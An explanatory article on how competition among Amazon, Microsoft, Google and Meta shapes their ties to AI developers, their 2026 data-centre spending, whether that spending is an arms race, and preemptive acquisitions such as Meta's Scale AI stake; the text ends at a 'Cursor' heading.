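# Competition among the largest cloud companies: its effect on AI acquisitions and the speed of AI releases

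## The cloud companies, the AI developers and the ties between them

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over the internet instead of owning the machines. A few very large companies dominate the business. Since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also competed in artificial intelligence (AI), supplying chips and data centres, models that run on them, and products that use the models. This rivalry leads them to buy AI companies, take shares in them and hire away their staff. It also affects how soon new models reach the public, and people disagree about whether the hurry makes AI less safe.

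### Who the companies are

A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centres on the largest scale. The biggest hyperscalers that rent out their data centres as cloud services are Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, usually counts as a hyperscaler too, although it builds data centres mainly for its own use.

An AI developer is a company that trains its own advanced AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model is Claude, are developers that no hyperscaler controls. Google owns Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, so it is both a hyperscaler and a developer. The other cloud companies are also moving toward being both. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Microsoft introduced seven models of its own in June 2026, and that on 1 December Amazon released Ergo, its first in-house model whose parameters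 anyone can download.

Nvidia supplies most of these companies with the processors that AI runs on. Three of its largest customers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, design their own AI chips to depend on it less, and Google now sells its chips to nearly 100 outside customers, according to Shivam. Nvidia also invests in companies that buy from it. In October 2026, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to buy $4 billion of Meta's shares as part of wider chip partnerships (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*).

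Several companies compete with the big three in selling computing power. Oracle, which has long sold database software, has about 4 percent of the cloud market, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). SpaceX, the rocket company, owns the AI developer formerly known as xAI and began selling cloud services only this year. The "neoclouds" are young companies, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, that specialise in renting out AI chips. Together they held 5 percent of the market in early 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026). By the second quarter, nine of them ranked among the world's top 40 cloud providers, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026).

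### Who holds how much of the cloud market

Cloud market figures usually come from Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm. Customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier, and AI-specific services made up about a third of the total, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) covers the third quarter of 2025, for comparison.

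| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Synergy's figures as given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | Synergy Research Group |
| Q1 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% | Computer Weekly |
| Q2 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | ITPro |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | TelecomTV |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grew by 39 percent over the year, its fastest rate in almost five years, but the market grew faster. Azure grew by 48 percent, also slightly slower than the market. Google Cloud's revenue rose by 103 percent, but this somewhat overstates its growth in cloud rental because the revenue includes chips that Google sold to other data-centre operators. Together the three still hold 61 percent of the market, down from 63 percent a year before.

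Estimates of cloud market share vary by research firm. For the last quarter of 2025, the research firm Omdia gave Amazon 32 percent, Microsoft 22 and Google 12, according to TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* (2026). Synergy's figures for the same quarter were 28, 21 and 14, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Both firms rank the three companies in the same order, but a change of one or two points means little unless the figures being compared come from the same firm.

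Synergy now lists AI developers among the cloud providers because they sell businesses direct access to their models. ChannelNews puts Anthropic's market share at 2 percent, and TelecomTV puts OpenAI's at about 1 percent. Both developers rent most of their computing power from providers ranked above them on Synergy's list.

### A trade that runs both ways

Training an advanced model and running it for customers both take a great many chips. Few young companies can build that capacity themselves, so most rent it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its $16.3 billion in revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports these figures from the prospectus that Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public.

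The cloud companies also sell the developers' models. A bank that already has an AWS account can buy Claude through it, and Amazon bills the bank, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Google and Microsoft offer the same service. Such sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that Anthropic paid the cloud companies about $351 million in fees for this service in 2025, on $2.16 billion of sales, or about 16 cents per dollar. That share may have changed since. Anthropic's payments to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but that sum includes payments to partners other than the cloud companies.

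When a customer paid $100 for Claude through Amazon in 2025, Amazon kept around $16 and Anthropic received $84. Anthropic's computing cost $7.3 billion that year, more than its entire revenue of $4.6 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors covered the gap, and two of the largest, Amazon and Google, also sold Anthropic its computing. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used the term "circular spending" for arrangements in which a developer must spend much of a cloud company's investment on that company's own services.

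Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the license was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud, although they would normally still appear first on Azure. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had contracts with AWS and Google Cloud by then. Early on, each developer had one cloud company backing it, but that pattern has largely disappeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic now each deal with all three hyperscalers.

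### Supplier, shareholder and rival at once

Amazon has several roles in Anthropic's business. It rents computing power to Anthropic, including nearly one million of its own Trainium2 chips by AWS's count, according to Mint's *Can Amazon’s Trainium chips reduce its dependence on Nvidia?* It also owns shares in Anthropic, resells Claude, and offers its own models, Nova and now Ergo, to the same business customers. Google does the same, with Gemini as its own model. Microsoft also supplies Anthropic and resells its models, and it bought shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

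Investing in an AI developer, supplying its computing and competing with it each protect a cloud company against a different outcome. If customers prefer Claude, Amazon earns rent and fees, and its Anthropic shares gain value. If they prefer another developer's model that also runs on AWS, the shares may fall, but Amazon still collects rent. If Anthropic moved its work to Google's data centres or demanded better terms, Amazon could offer its own models. A cloud company that can afford all these roles therefore has good reason to combine them, even while it tries to beat the developer in the market.

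The arrangement is less comfortable for the developer. Anthropic's prospectus describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Hindustan Times. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. Almost two years earlier, FTC staff had raised a similar concern that the partnerships give cloud companies information about models, finances and customers' usage that outsiders lack, and that the cloud companies may be able to use it to build competing products. The staff listed this as something to watch and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Anthropic also presents the ties as an advantage, because they give it access to sales networks that it could hardly build alone.

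### Four kinds of tie

The loosest tie is a supply contract, in which a developer pays for computing power. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That would be more than $9 billion a quarter, while SpaceX's entire cloud revenue in the third quarter was roughly $5 billion, about 3 percent of the market. A new cloud business can thus depend on a single developer for its success or failure, even when the two companies sell competing models, as Anthropic and SpaceX do.

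In the second kind, the investor takes a minority stake, a shareholding too small to give control, and the developer makes a compute commitment, a promise to buy a stated amount of computing power from the investor. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing contract with AWS, according to Index.vn's *openai and microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* (2026).

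In a license-and-hire deal, also known as a reverse acquihire, the buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its key staff, but the owners keep the company. Microsoft did this with the startup Inflection AI in March 2024. Some newer deals differ from this pattern in part. PYMNTS's *Amazon Acquires Tech and Staff From AI Startup Decart* (2026) reports that Amazon announced in November 2026 that it would take on the founders, researchers and engineers of Decart, an Israeli startup whose software makes AI models run faster on different chips. Amazon is buying the software outright instead of licensing it, but it is not buying Decart's AI models, according to RTTNews' *Amazon To Acquire Decart AI Technology And Team* (2026).

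A full purchase gives the buyer all of a company's staff, technology, customers and debts. Large purchases often need approval from competition authorities before they can close. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is the best-known full purchase in AI. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators consent.

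How a cloud company can tie itself to an AI developer depends a good deal on the developer's size. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, close to half of Microsoft's $3.8 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Hardly any company could afford to buy it at that price. Cloud companies therefore compete for the largest developers mostly through contracts and stakes, and use purchases and license-and-hire deals for smaller ones.

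### Chronology

- 2014: Google buys DeepMind, a London AI laboratory.
- 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI and becomes its exclusive partner, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) recalls.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and public interest in AI rises sharply.
- 2023: Google invests $550 million in Anthropic and agrees to put in up to $2 billion more, according to the FTC. Amazon also begins to fund Anthropic.
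- 2024: The first large license-and-hire deals follow one another within months: Microsoft with Inflection AI, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI.
- 2025: OpenAI, by now a buyer itself, acquires the hardware startup io in a deal worth around $6.5 billion. In November Anthropic signs a cloud contract with Microsoft, the long-standing partner of its main rival.
- February to April 2026: Amazon agrees to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights come to an end.
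- September 2026: Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face.
- November 2026: Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq stock exchange on the 19th, the first of the leading independent developers to do so, and raises $81.3 billion. Four days later Amazon announces the Decart deal.

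## When competition in spending becomes an arms race

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, expect their combined capital expenditure to exceed $700 billion in 2026. This is spending on long-lived assets, mainly data centres, chips and power supply. Commentators often call it an arms race, but whether the term fits depends on why the companies spend, not only on how much.

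### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is a contest in which each side spends more because the other does, though each would prefer that both spent less. The usual example is two countries that keep adding warships to match each other and end up poorer but no safer. Calling the cloud companies' spending an arms race therefore implies both that each company spends more because its rivals do and that all of them would be better off if they all spent less. The definition also covers rivals who bid for the same startup or rush their safety tests, but data centres are the simplest case.

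Companies in ordinary competition respond to one another too. When one seller cuts its prices, others often follow, and all of them may wish that nobody had started, but customers get the money that the sellers give up. In an arms race, the money goes into equipment that mainly offsets the rival's equipment. The two can overlap, since surplus data centres can also make computing cheaper for customers.

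In an investment boom, many companies spend more at the same time because they see the same opportunity. When a town gets an airport, several hotels may go up at once, and each owner might have built even if the others had not. Companies can also make the same mistake. The blog essay *AI Capex Arms Race* recounts how telecoms companies in the 1990s laid fibre-optic cable, relying on a claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Traffic actually doubled about once a year, and by 2001 only 5 percent of the installed fibre was in use. The essay treats this as an example of racing, but a shared error about demand could have led to much of the same overbuilding.

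In a patent race, the first company to invent something gets the exclusive right to it, the others get nothing, and the race ends. Competition in cloud computing doesn't end this way, and several companies can earn money from it every year. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, treats AI as falling between these two cases. In its model, AI companies compete for a few dominant positions, and the winners take most of the market.

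### A worked example

Suppose two cloud companies, A and B, share a market equally. Each must choose between a small building programme costing $50 billion and a large one costing $100 billion. The small programme can handle enough work to bring in $120 billion over the life of the equipment, and the large one can handle twice as much. Existing customers bring each company $120 billion. At first, demand does not grow.

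If both build small, each earns $120 billion minus $50 billion, or $70 billion. If both build large, each still takes in $120 billion because there are no new customers. Each then earns only $20 billion. If A alone builds large, it can use its spare capacity to attract customers from B. B loses $60 billion in revenue, but A gains only $40 billion because it has to offer discounts. A then earns $60 billion and B earns $10 billion. The table gives profits in billions of dollars, with A's profit first.

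| Demand does not grow | B builds small | B builds large |
|---|---|---|
| A builds small | 70, 70 | 10, 60 |
| A builds large | 60, 10 | 20, 20 |

If A expects B to build small, A does best to build small too, because it would earn $70 billion instead of $60 billion. If A expects B to build large, A does best to build large, because it would earn $20 billion instead of $10 billion. B is in the same position. The result is an arms race if each expects the other to build large: both do so, and each earns $20 billion when it could have earned $70 billion.

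Now suppose demand doubles and everything else stays the same. New customers fill the large programmes, so neither company needs to take customers from the other. A large programme earns $240 billion minus $100 billion, or $140 billion. A small one still earns $70 billion.

| Demand doubles | B builds small | B builds large |
|---|---|---|
| A builds small | 70, 70 | 70, 140 |
| A builds large | 140, 70 | 140, 140 |

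Both companies again spend $100 billion. But A would now build large regardless of what B did, and an agreement to build small would halve each company's profit. You could not distinguish this case from the arms race by looking only at the spending.

Economists call one case between these extremes a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, demand grows by 25 percent, which adds $60 billion of work. If only A builds large, it takes all the new work and some of B's customers, and earns $120 billion, while B earns $10 billion. If both build large, they split the new work and earn $50 billion each. Building large is now more profitable whatever the rival does, but each company would earn more, $70 billion, if both built small. This is an arms race only in a looser sense, since A would build large even if B held back.

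Whether the companies would restrain their spending depends on how fast demand grows. If demand is flat, each company would keep a promise to build small as long as it trusted the other to do the same. If demand grows by 25 percent, each would profit from breaking the promise. Above about 42 percent, both companies earn more when both build large, so they have no reason to want an agreement.

In *The AI Investment Cycle*, Goswami (2026) argues that the large technology companies are in a prisoner's dilemma because falling behind could destroy a company, while overinvesting would only cost it money. Whether he is right depends on facts about demand and rivalry that cannot be inferred from the size of the spending.

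### What the companies have spent and promised

The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By early February 2026 they were forecasting about $650 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). After first-quarter results, the Financial Times put their planned spending for the year at about $725 billion.

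Later forecasts stayed close to that level. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gives these plans for 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Company | As of January | As of July | As of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

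In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars that year.

Comparing such totals requires caution because analysts count spending differently. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the 2025 spending of the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion, which is less than the Financial Times figure for four. A bigger budget also does not always buy more capacity. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) attributes part of the upward revisions to supply constraints, especially in memory chips, presumably because scarce chips cost more.

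By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had also signed commitments for more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet accounted for more than $1 trillion and Meta for more than $800 billion. A similar count in July came to about $2.4 trillion, but it left out Oracle.

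This total combines short-term orders with leases that run for as long as 30 years, and some of the money is not for data centres, so it is not comparable with a year's capital expenditure. It does show how hard it would be to change course, because a company that has signed a long lease must keep paying even if its rivals slow down and it would like to do the same.

The spending has already used up much of the companies' spare cash. By Fitzgerald's count, the four had $62 billion left after capital expenditure in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

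### Evidence that rivalry drives the spending

Several executives have said that they worry more about spending too little than too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. In October 2026 Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, defended investing for long-term growth, saying, "By the time you need it, it’s too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

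These statements are weaker evidence of an arms race than they sound. A company with no rivals could make them too, because data centres take time to build and a company with too few must turn customers away. Heffernan, who defends the spending in the opinion piece *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated*, says that the computing power available today comes from decisions made about two years ago. Pichai's remark supports the arms-race view only if the loss he fears is to competitors.

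Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made that connection more directly. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* includes his December 2025 remark that there was a lot of pressure to push ahead because companies compete with one another and because the United States must compete with authoritarian adversaries. But Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so his remarks are better evidence of the pressure on cloud customers than of the motives of the companies that build the capacity.

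In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta discussed the danger of overbuilding, describing how builders of railways and fibre networks took on too much debt and how many failed when demand was slow to arrive. Meta has since raised its spending plans. Zuckerberg may fear his rivals more than a bust, or he may expect AI to pay off. Andy Jassy gave the more optimistic explanation for Amazon, writing in April 2026 that AI was not in a bubble, at least for Amazon, and that the returns would be attractive.

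All these executives have an interest in persuading shareholders that the spending is necessary. The spending is an arms race only if they would prefer that everyone spent less, and their statements don't show whether they would.

Companies' spending is a useful check on what their executives say. Apple has made no comparably large increase in AI investment, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), so being a technology giant does not by itself force a company to match the others. But Apple does not rent out data centres and has no cloud customers to lose. Meta is a more informative case because it builds mainly for its own use, so orders from cloud customers can hardly explain its budget of at least $135 billion. Fear of falling behind is a plausible reason for that budget, although Meta's executives also expect its AI model, Muse, to become highly profitable as running costs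 fall.

### Evidence that demand drives the spending

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have customers waiting. Amazon's cloud business has a backlog of $578 billion in orders, more than double its earlier level, according to AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Heffernan puts Google Cloud's backlog at $561 billion. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply", according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion at that time because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Advanced chips and power for data centres remain scarce across the industry, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

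Cloud revenue at the three companies is growing by 39 to 103 percent a year, so the situation looks more like the example in which demand doubles than the one in which it stays flat. There is still reason to discount the backlogs. As Goswami points out, some orders, such as OpenAI's with AWS, come from AI developers that the cloud companies themselves finance, so the same money comes back as demand. These orders are real contracts, but they are weaker evidence of what businesses and consumers will eventually pay for AI.

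An arms race can also cause shortages. If four companies order chips from the same few manufacturers because each fears that the others will get them first, their rivalry helps create the shortage. A shortage today also does not show whether there will be enough customers for the data centres that open in 2028.

Wachter and Wachter estimate how large a boom would justify the spending. They note that the five largest firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in step with their investment. In their model, the investment projected through 2027 corresponds to a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. A company that expected a boom of that size would have good reason to build heavily even without rivals, though it could turn out to be badly wrong.

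### Would the companies gain if all spent less?

This is the hardest part to establish, because nobody can observe what the companies would earn under mutual restraint. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, a paper from June 2026, offers a partial yardstick. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) treats an AI investment as paying for itself in a given year if

AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure ÷ useful life + operating costs + cost of capital × invested capital.

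Alphabet plans to buy about $200 billion of equipment in 2026. If that equipment lasts six years and capital costs 10 percent a year, it must bring in about $33 billion a year to cover its wear and $20 billion to cover the cost of capital, before any spending on power or staff. If it lasts only four years, the total rises from $53 billion to $70 billion a year.

Even an investment that passes this test could be part of an arms race, because its revenue may come from customers won from a rival. The paper therefore also examines whether the spending creates additional cash flow or only preserves a company's competitive position. It describes the cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, since a company that stopped investing could lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers.

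*The AI investment race* goes further and estimates the size of the excess investment. In its model, calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, companies invest around 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if demand responds less to price. Purely as an illustration, applying the lower ratio to $730 billion would make about $490 billion efficient and the remaining $240 billion excessive.

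This estimate is limited as evidence of an arms race in two ways. First, it compares spending with the level that is best for society, whereas an arms race is defined by what would be best for the companies. The companies' preferred level is probably even lower, because they do not count the benefits that customers keep. Second, and more importantly, the model assumes that companies are competing for a few dominant positions, so it cannot establish that they are, only estimate how much they would overspend if they were.

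Demand is therefore the better-documented explanation for most of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's spending in 2026. Rivalry probably adds to that spending, but nobody has measured by how much, and the argument that all three would gain from restraint still rests on theoretical models.

### What would separate the two explanations

The most useful evidence would come from a company choosing to cut its spending plans. In the example with flat demand, A would also cut back once it believed B's cut was real, whereas with doubled demand it would keep building. If rivals followed a cut even though their own orders had not fallen, that would be strong evidence of an arms race.

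If the rivals kept spending after one company cut back, their profits would help show whether the companies had been in a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's profit rises from $50 billion to $120 billion when B cuts back, largely because A takes business from B. With doubled demand, A's profit is $140 billion either way. No such test took place among the four companies in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their spending plans, and Microsoft made a small cut in October because deliveries were late.

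A fall in demand would also help show whether fear of rivals is driving the spending. The bank UBS has listed signs that could mark a turning point, including slower revenue growth at AI developers, weaker use of cloud capacity, and falling AI prices that fail to attract enough new usage, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. If those signs appeared and the companies still raised their budgets, current orders could no longer explain the spending, and fear of rivals would become a more likely reason. Spending in the first few quarters would be hard to interpret, though, because the companies would still be paying for equipment and leases they had committed to when demand was strong.

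## Buying a company to keep it from a rival

A preemptive acquisition is a purchase made mainly to keep a company from a rival. Every cloud company can build data centres, but only one can buy a particular startup, so a company that passes up a purchase may later face a rival that made it. Nearly every buyer also means to use what it buys, so this motive is hard to isolate. A useful test is whether the buyer would have paid the same price if it had known that no rival could ever own the company.

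### Other reasons to buy

Buyers usually give other reasons, including two that don't depend on who else might buy the company. One is to save time. A company that would need two years to build a coding tool may prefer to buy a finished one, even at a high price. The other is that two businesses can be worth more together than apart if they have what economists call complementary assets. For example, a startup with many users and too few chips gains from an owner that has chips and wants users.

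A company may also buy another to shut down its product. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) studied this in the drug industry, where a company sometimes buys a smaller one that is developing a competing drug, then stops the project. They called this a "killer acquisition". They estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the industry's acquisitions were of this kind, according to Benkert, Letina and Liu's *Startup Acquisitions* (2025).

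A killer acquisition removes a competing product, whereas the target of a preemptive acquisition may work in an entirely different market, and its product may survive. A buyer that closes a product may also have bought the company for another reason. Facebook (now Meta) bought the file-sharing startup Drop.io in 2010 and promptly shut it down, but hired its chief executive. Defenders of such deals call them acquihires, meaning purchases made to hire the staff, and consider them harmless. Benkert and colleagues tested that view.

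### The older argument about monopolies

Economists first analyzed preemption in patenting. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that a monopolist can have more reason than a newcomer to pay for an invention that would let the newcomer enter the market.

Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year. If a newcomer gets the patent on a substitute product, competition leaves the monopolist earning $40 million and the newcomer $30 million. The patent is therefore worth at most $30 million a year to the newcomer but up to $60 million to the monopolist, which would otherwise lose that much. The monopolist outbids the newcomer and may then leave the patent unused. This result holds whenever two competitors together earn less than one monopolist, as they usually do because competition pushes prices down.

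Gilbert and Newbery's argument fits the cloud companies only loosely, because none of them is a monopolist. If Amazon paid to keep a newcomer out, Microsoft and Google would benefit without paying, so each company has some reason to wait for another to act. Keeping newcomers out also gets expensive if many of them have workable substitutes, because the monopolist must buy out each one. Nvidia, which has the biggest share of the market for AI chips, is closer to the monopolist in Gilbert and Newbery's argument.

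### How buying a poorly matched team can pay

Benkert and colleagues study two equally strong competing firms and a startup in an unrelated market, so neither firm can be buying the startup to eliminate a potential competitor. A firm that buys the startup closes it and puts the staff to work on its own products.

A team that is a good match for its buyer adds more to the buyer's profit than the startup earned alone, while a poor match adds less. The other firm loses customers to the improved buyer, and it loses more if the match is good. When each firm decides, it knows whether the team would suit it, but it knows only the probability that the team would suit its rival.

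Firm 1 discovers the startup first and can make an offer. If the founder accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, Firm 2 can make an offer. In the basic version, the buyer has all the bargaining power, so the founder receives only what the startup would have earned alone.

Suppose each firm earns $100 million and the startup earns $10 million. If the startup's team is a good match for the buyer, it adds $30 million to the buyer's profit and the other firm loses $20 million; if the match is poor, the gain is $6 million and the loss is $3 million. The table gives profits in millions of dollars after the buyer has paid $10 million for the startup.

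| What happens | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys | 100 | 100 |
| Firm 1 buys, poor match | 96 | 97 |
| Firm 1 buys, good match | 120 | 80 |
| Firm 2 buys, good match | 80 | 120 |

Firm 2 moves last and has nobody to preempt, so it buys only if the match is good. Firm 1 may buy even when its own match is poor. Suppose it would pay $10 million for a team that adds $6 million, a loss of $4 million. If it doesn't buy and Firm 2 turns out to be a good match, Firm 1 loses $20 million. At a 50 percent chance of that, not buying costs Firm 1 $10 million on average, so it does better to buy. At a 10 percent chance, not buying costs only $2 million on average, so Firm 1 leaves the startup alone.

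In general, a poorly matched Firm 1 buys if

probability that the rival is a good match ≥ loss on the purchase in isolation ÷ loss if a well-matched rival buys the team.

In the example, that is 4 ÷ 20, or 20 percent. Benkert and colleagues call the result talent hoarding, in which a firm employs people who would be more productive elsewhere. Firm 1 and the startup together earned $110 million before the purchase and $106 million after it. The waste is greater if Firm 2 was a good match, because the team would have added $30 million there.

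A firm cannot sell its employees, but it can sell or license a patent it bought preemptively to a rival that has a better use for it, and both firms can gain. In an extended version of the model, a poorly matched buyer therefore keeps the people and sells the technology to a well-matched rival. The sale makes hoarding more common because it covers part of the cost of the purchase.

### Customers and the hired staff

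When the buyer closes the startup, the startup's customers lose its product. The buyer's customers benefit if it passes on some of its efficiency gains. Suppose the product was worth $9 million to the startup's customers, and customers in the buyer's market gain $3 million from a poor match or $15 million from a good one. Customers overall then lose $6 million from a poor match and gain $6 million from a good one.

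When the probability of a good match is below 20 percent, buying a poorly matched company to keep it from a rival is unprofitable, so only well-matched firms buy, and customers gain from every purchase. Between 20 and 50 percent, Firm 1 buys whether or not it is a good match, and customers lose on average because most of its purchases are poor matches. Above 50 percent, good matches are common enough that customers gain on average again.

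With these numbers, a ban on acquihires would help customers only if the probability is in the middle range, and a competition authority is unlikely to know the probability. Blocking only the poor matches would be better, but the authority would have to tell them from the good ones. Benkert and colleagues leave open whether stricter checks would do more good than harm.

Hoarding brings the hired staff more offers and sometimes more layoffs. The paper shows this by adding a second period in which a downturn can turn a good match into a poor one. If the downturn probably hit both firms, Firm 1 has less reason to fear that Firm 2 could make better use of the team, so it stops paying to keep the team. Layoffs rise when downturns are likely or tend to hit both firms together.

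The paper suggests this may have contributed to the technology industry's layoffs in 2022, which also followed rapid hiring during the pandemic and a rise in interest rates. It cites studies finding that staff who arrive through an acquisition leave more often than ordinary recruits. That fits the model, but some of them may leave because they prefer working at startups.

### How well the model fits AI companies

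In the model, hoarding depends heavily on Firm 1 finding the startup before its rival does. Benkert and colleagues support this with an FTC review of purchases by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft from 2010 to 2019. About 65 percent of the deals cost less than $25 million, and more than half of the targets had fewer than ten employees. But the review covered only deals that the companies did not have to report to the authorities in advance, so most were bound to be small.

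Talent hoarding explains small, early purchases better than it explains the largest deals. AI companies that sell for billions are well known long before anyone buys them. If both firms know about the startup and bid at the same time, the well-matched one usually wins, as in the example above. A founder with several bidders can also demand more. If the founder gets half of the gains from a sale, the threshold in the example rises from 20 to 40 percent, and if the founder gets more than 80 percent, hoarding is no longer profitable at all.

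Hoarding also depends on the number of competitors. It disappears when there are very many, because each has little to lose from one rival's purchase. But it can be more common with three firms than with two, because the third firm is another potential buyer that might be a good match. The three-firm case is relevant to the cloud market, which has three large companies.

Preemption also fails if the rival can find another team that is just as good. Firm 1 would then lose the $20 million anyway, plus the $4 million it wasted. The evidence that AI talent is that scarce is mixed. The sums companies pay to keep researchers suggest they believe it is. But KSL's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $13B* notes that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai have models that match the best American ones at some tasks, including writing code, and cost less to use. Capable teams evidently exist outside the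 group that American companies bid for.

Many purchases of AI startups rescue companies that are running out of money. If the startup in the example could earn only $4 million alone, even a poorly matched Firm 1 would gain from buying it, because the team adds $6 million. That gain is enough to explain the purchase, even if Firm 1 doesn't fear a rival. Customers lose little, since the product might have disappeared anyway. A rescue can still be preemptive if a rival wanted the same team, but a low price alone isn't evidence that it was.

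In the model, the startup does no business with either firm, but many AI companies supply several rivals at once. The buyer of such a company can also hurt competitors by withholding the product or using it to learn about their plans. Meta's deal with Scale AI, SpaceX's purchase of Cursor and Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face all involve a company of this kind.

### Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels the data used to train AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Scale's customers included several of Meta's competitors. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with the company. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, though it said it had begun doing so before the deal.

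Judged by what Meta has used, its clearest gain was Wang and the colleagues who came with him. Meta also got a large stake in Scale, a supplier of training data, but the departures made that stake less valuable. Losing Scale's largest customer would have been a serious setback if Meta had invested mainly to earn a return on Scale's existing business.

Meta's gain from keeping the company from its rivals is less clear. It did not need to refuse service to anyone, because customers had their own reason to leave, since labelling work can reveal what a developer is training its next model to do. They lost a supplier they knew, but other companies label data too, so the harm was probably temporary. Keeping Wang away from other developers may have been worth more to Meta. One would need to know whether a competitor had been trying to hire him or buy the company before calling that preemption.

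A firm can preempt a rival by buying only a stake in a startup. Benkert and colleagues find that a poorly matched firm may prefer a stake to a full acquisition if the stake gives it a good chance of blocking a sale to the rival. Each such investment wastes less than a full acquihire because the startup keeps operating, but firms make them more often. The Scale deal fits neither case exactly, because it combined a large stake with hiring the chief executive.

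### Cursor

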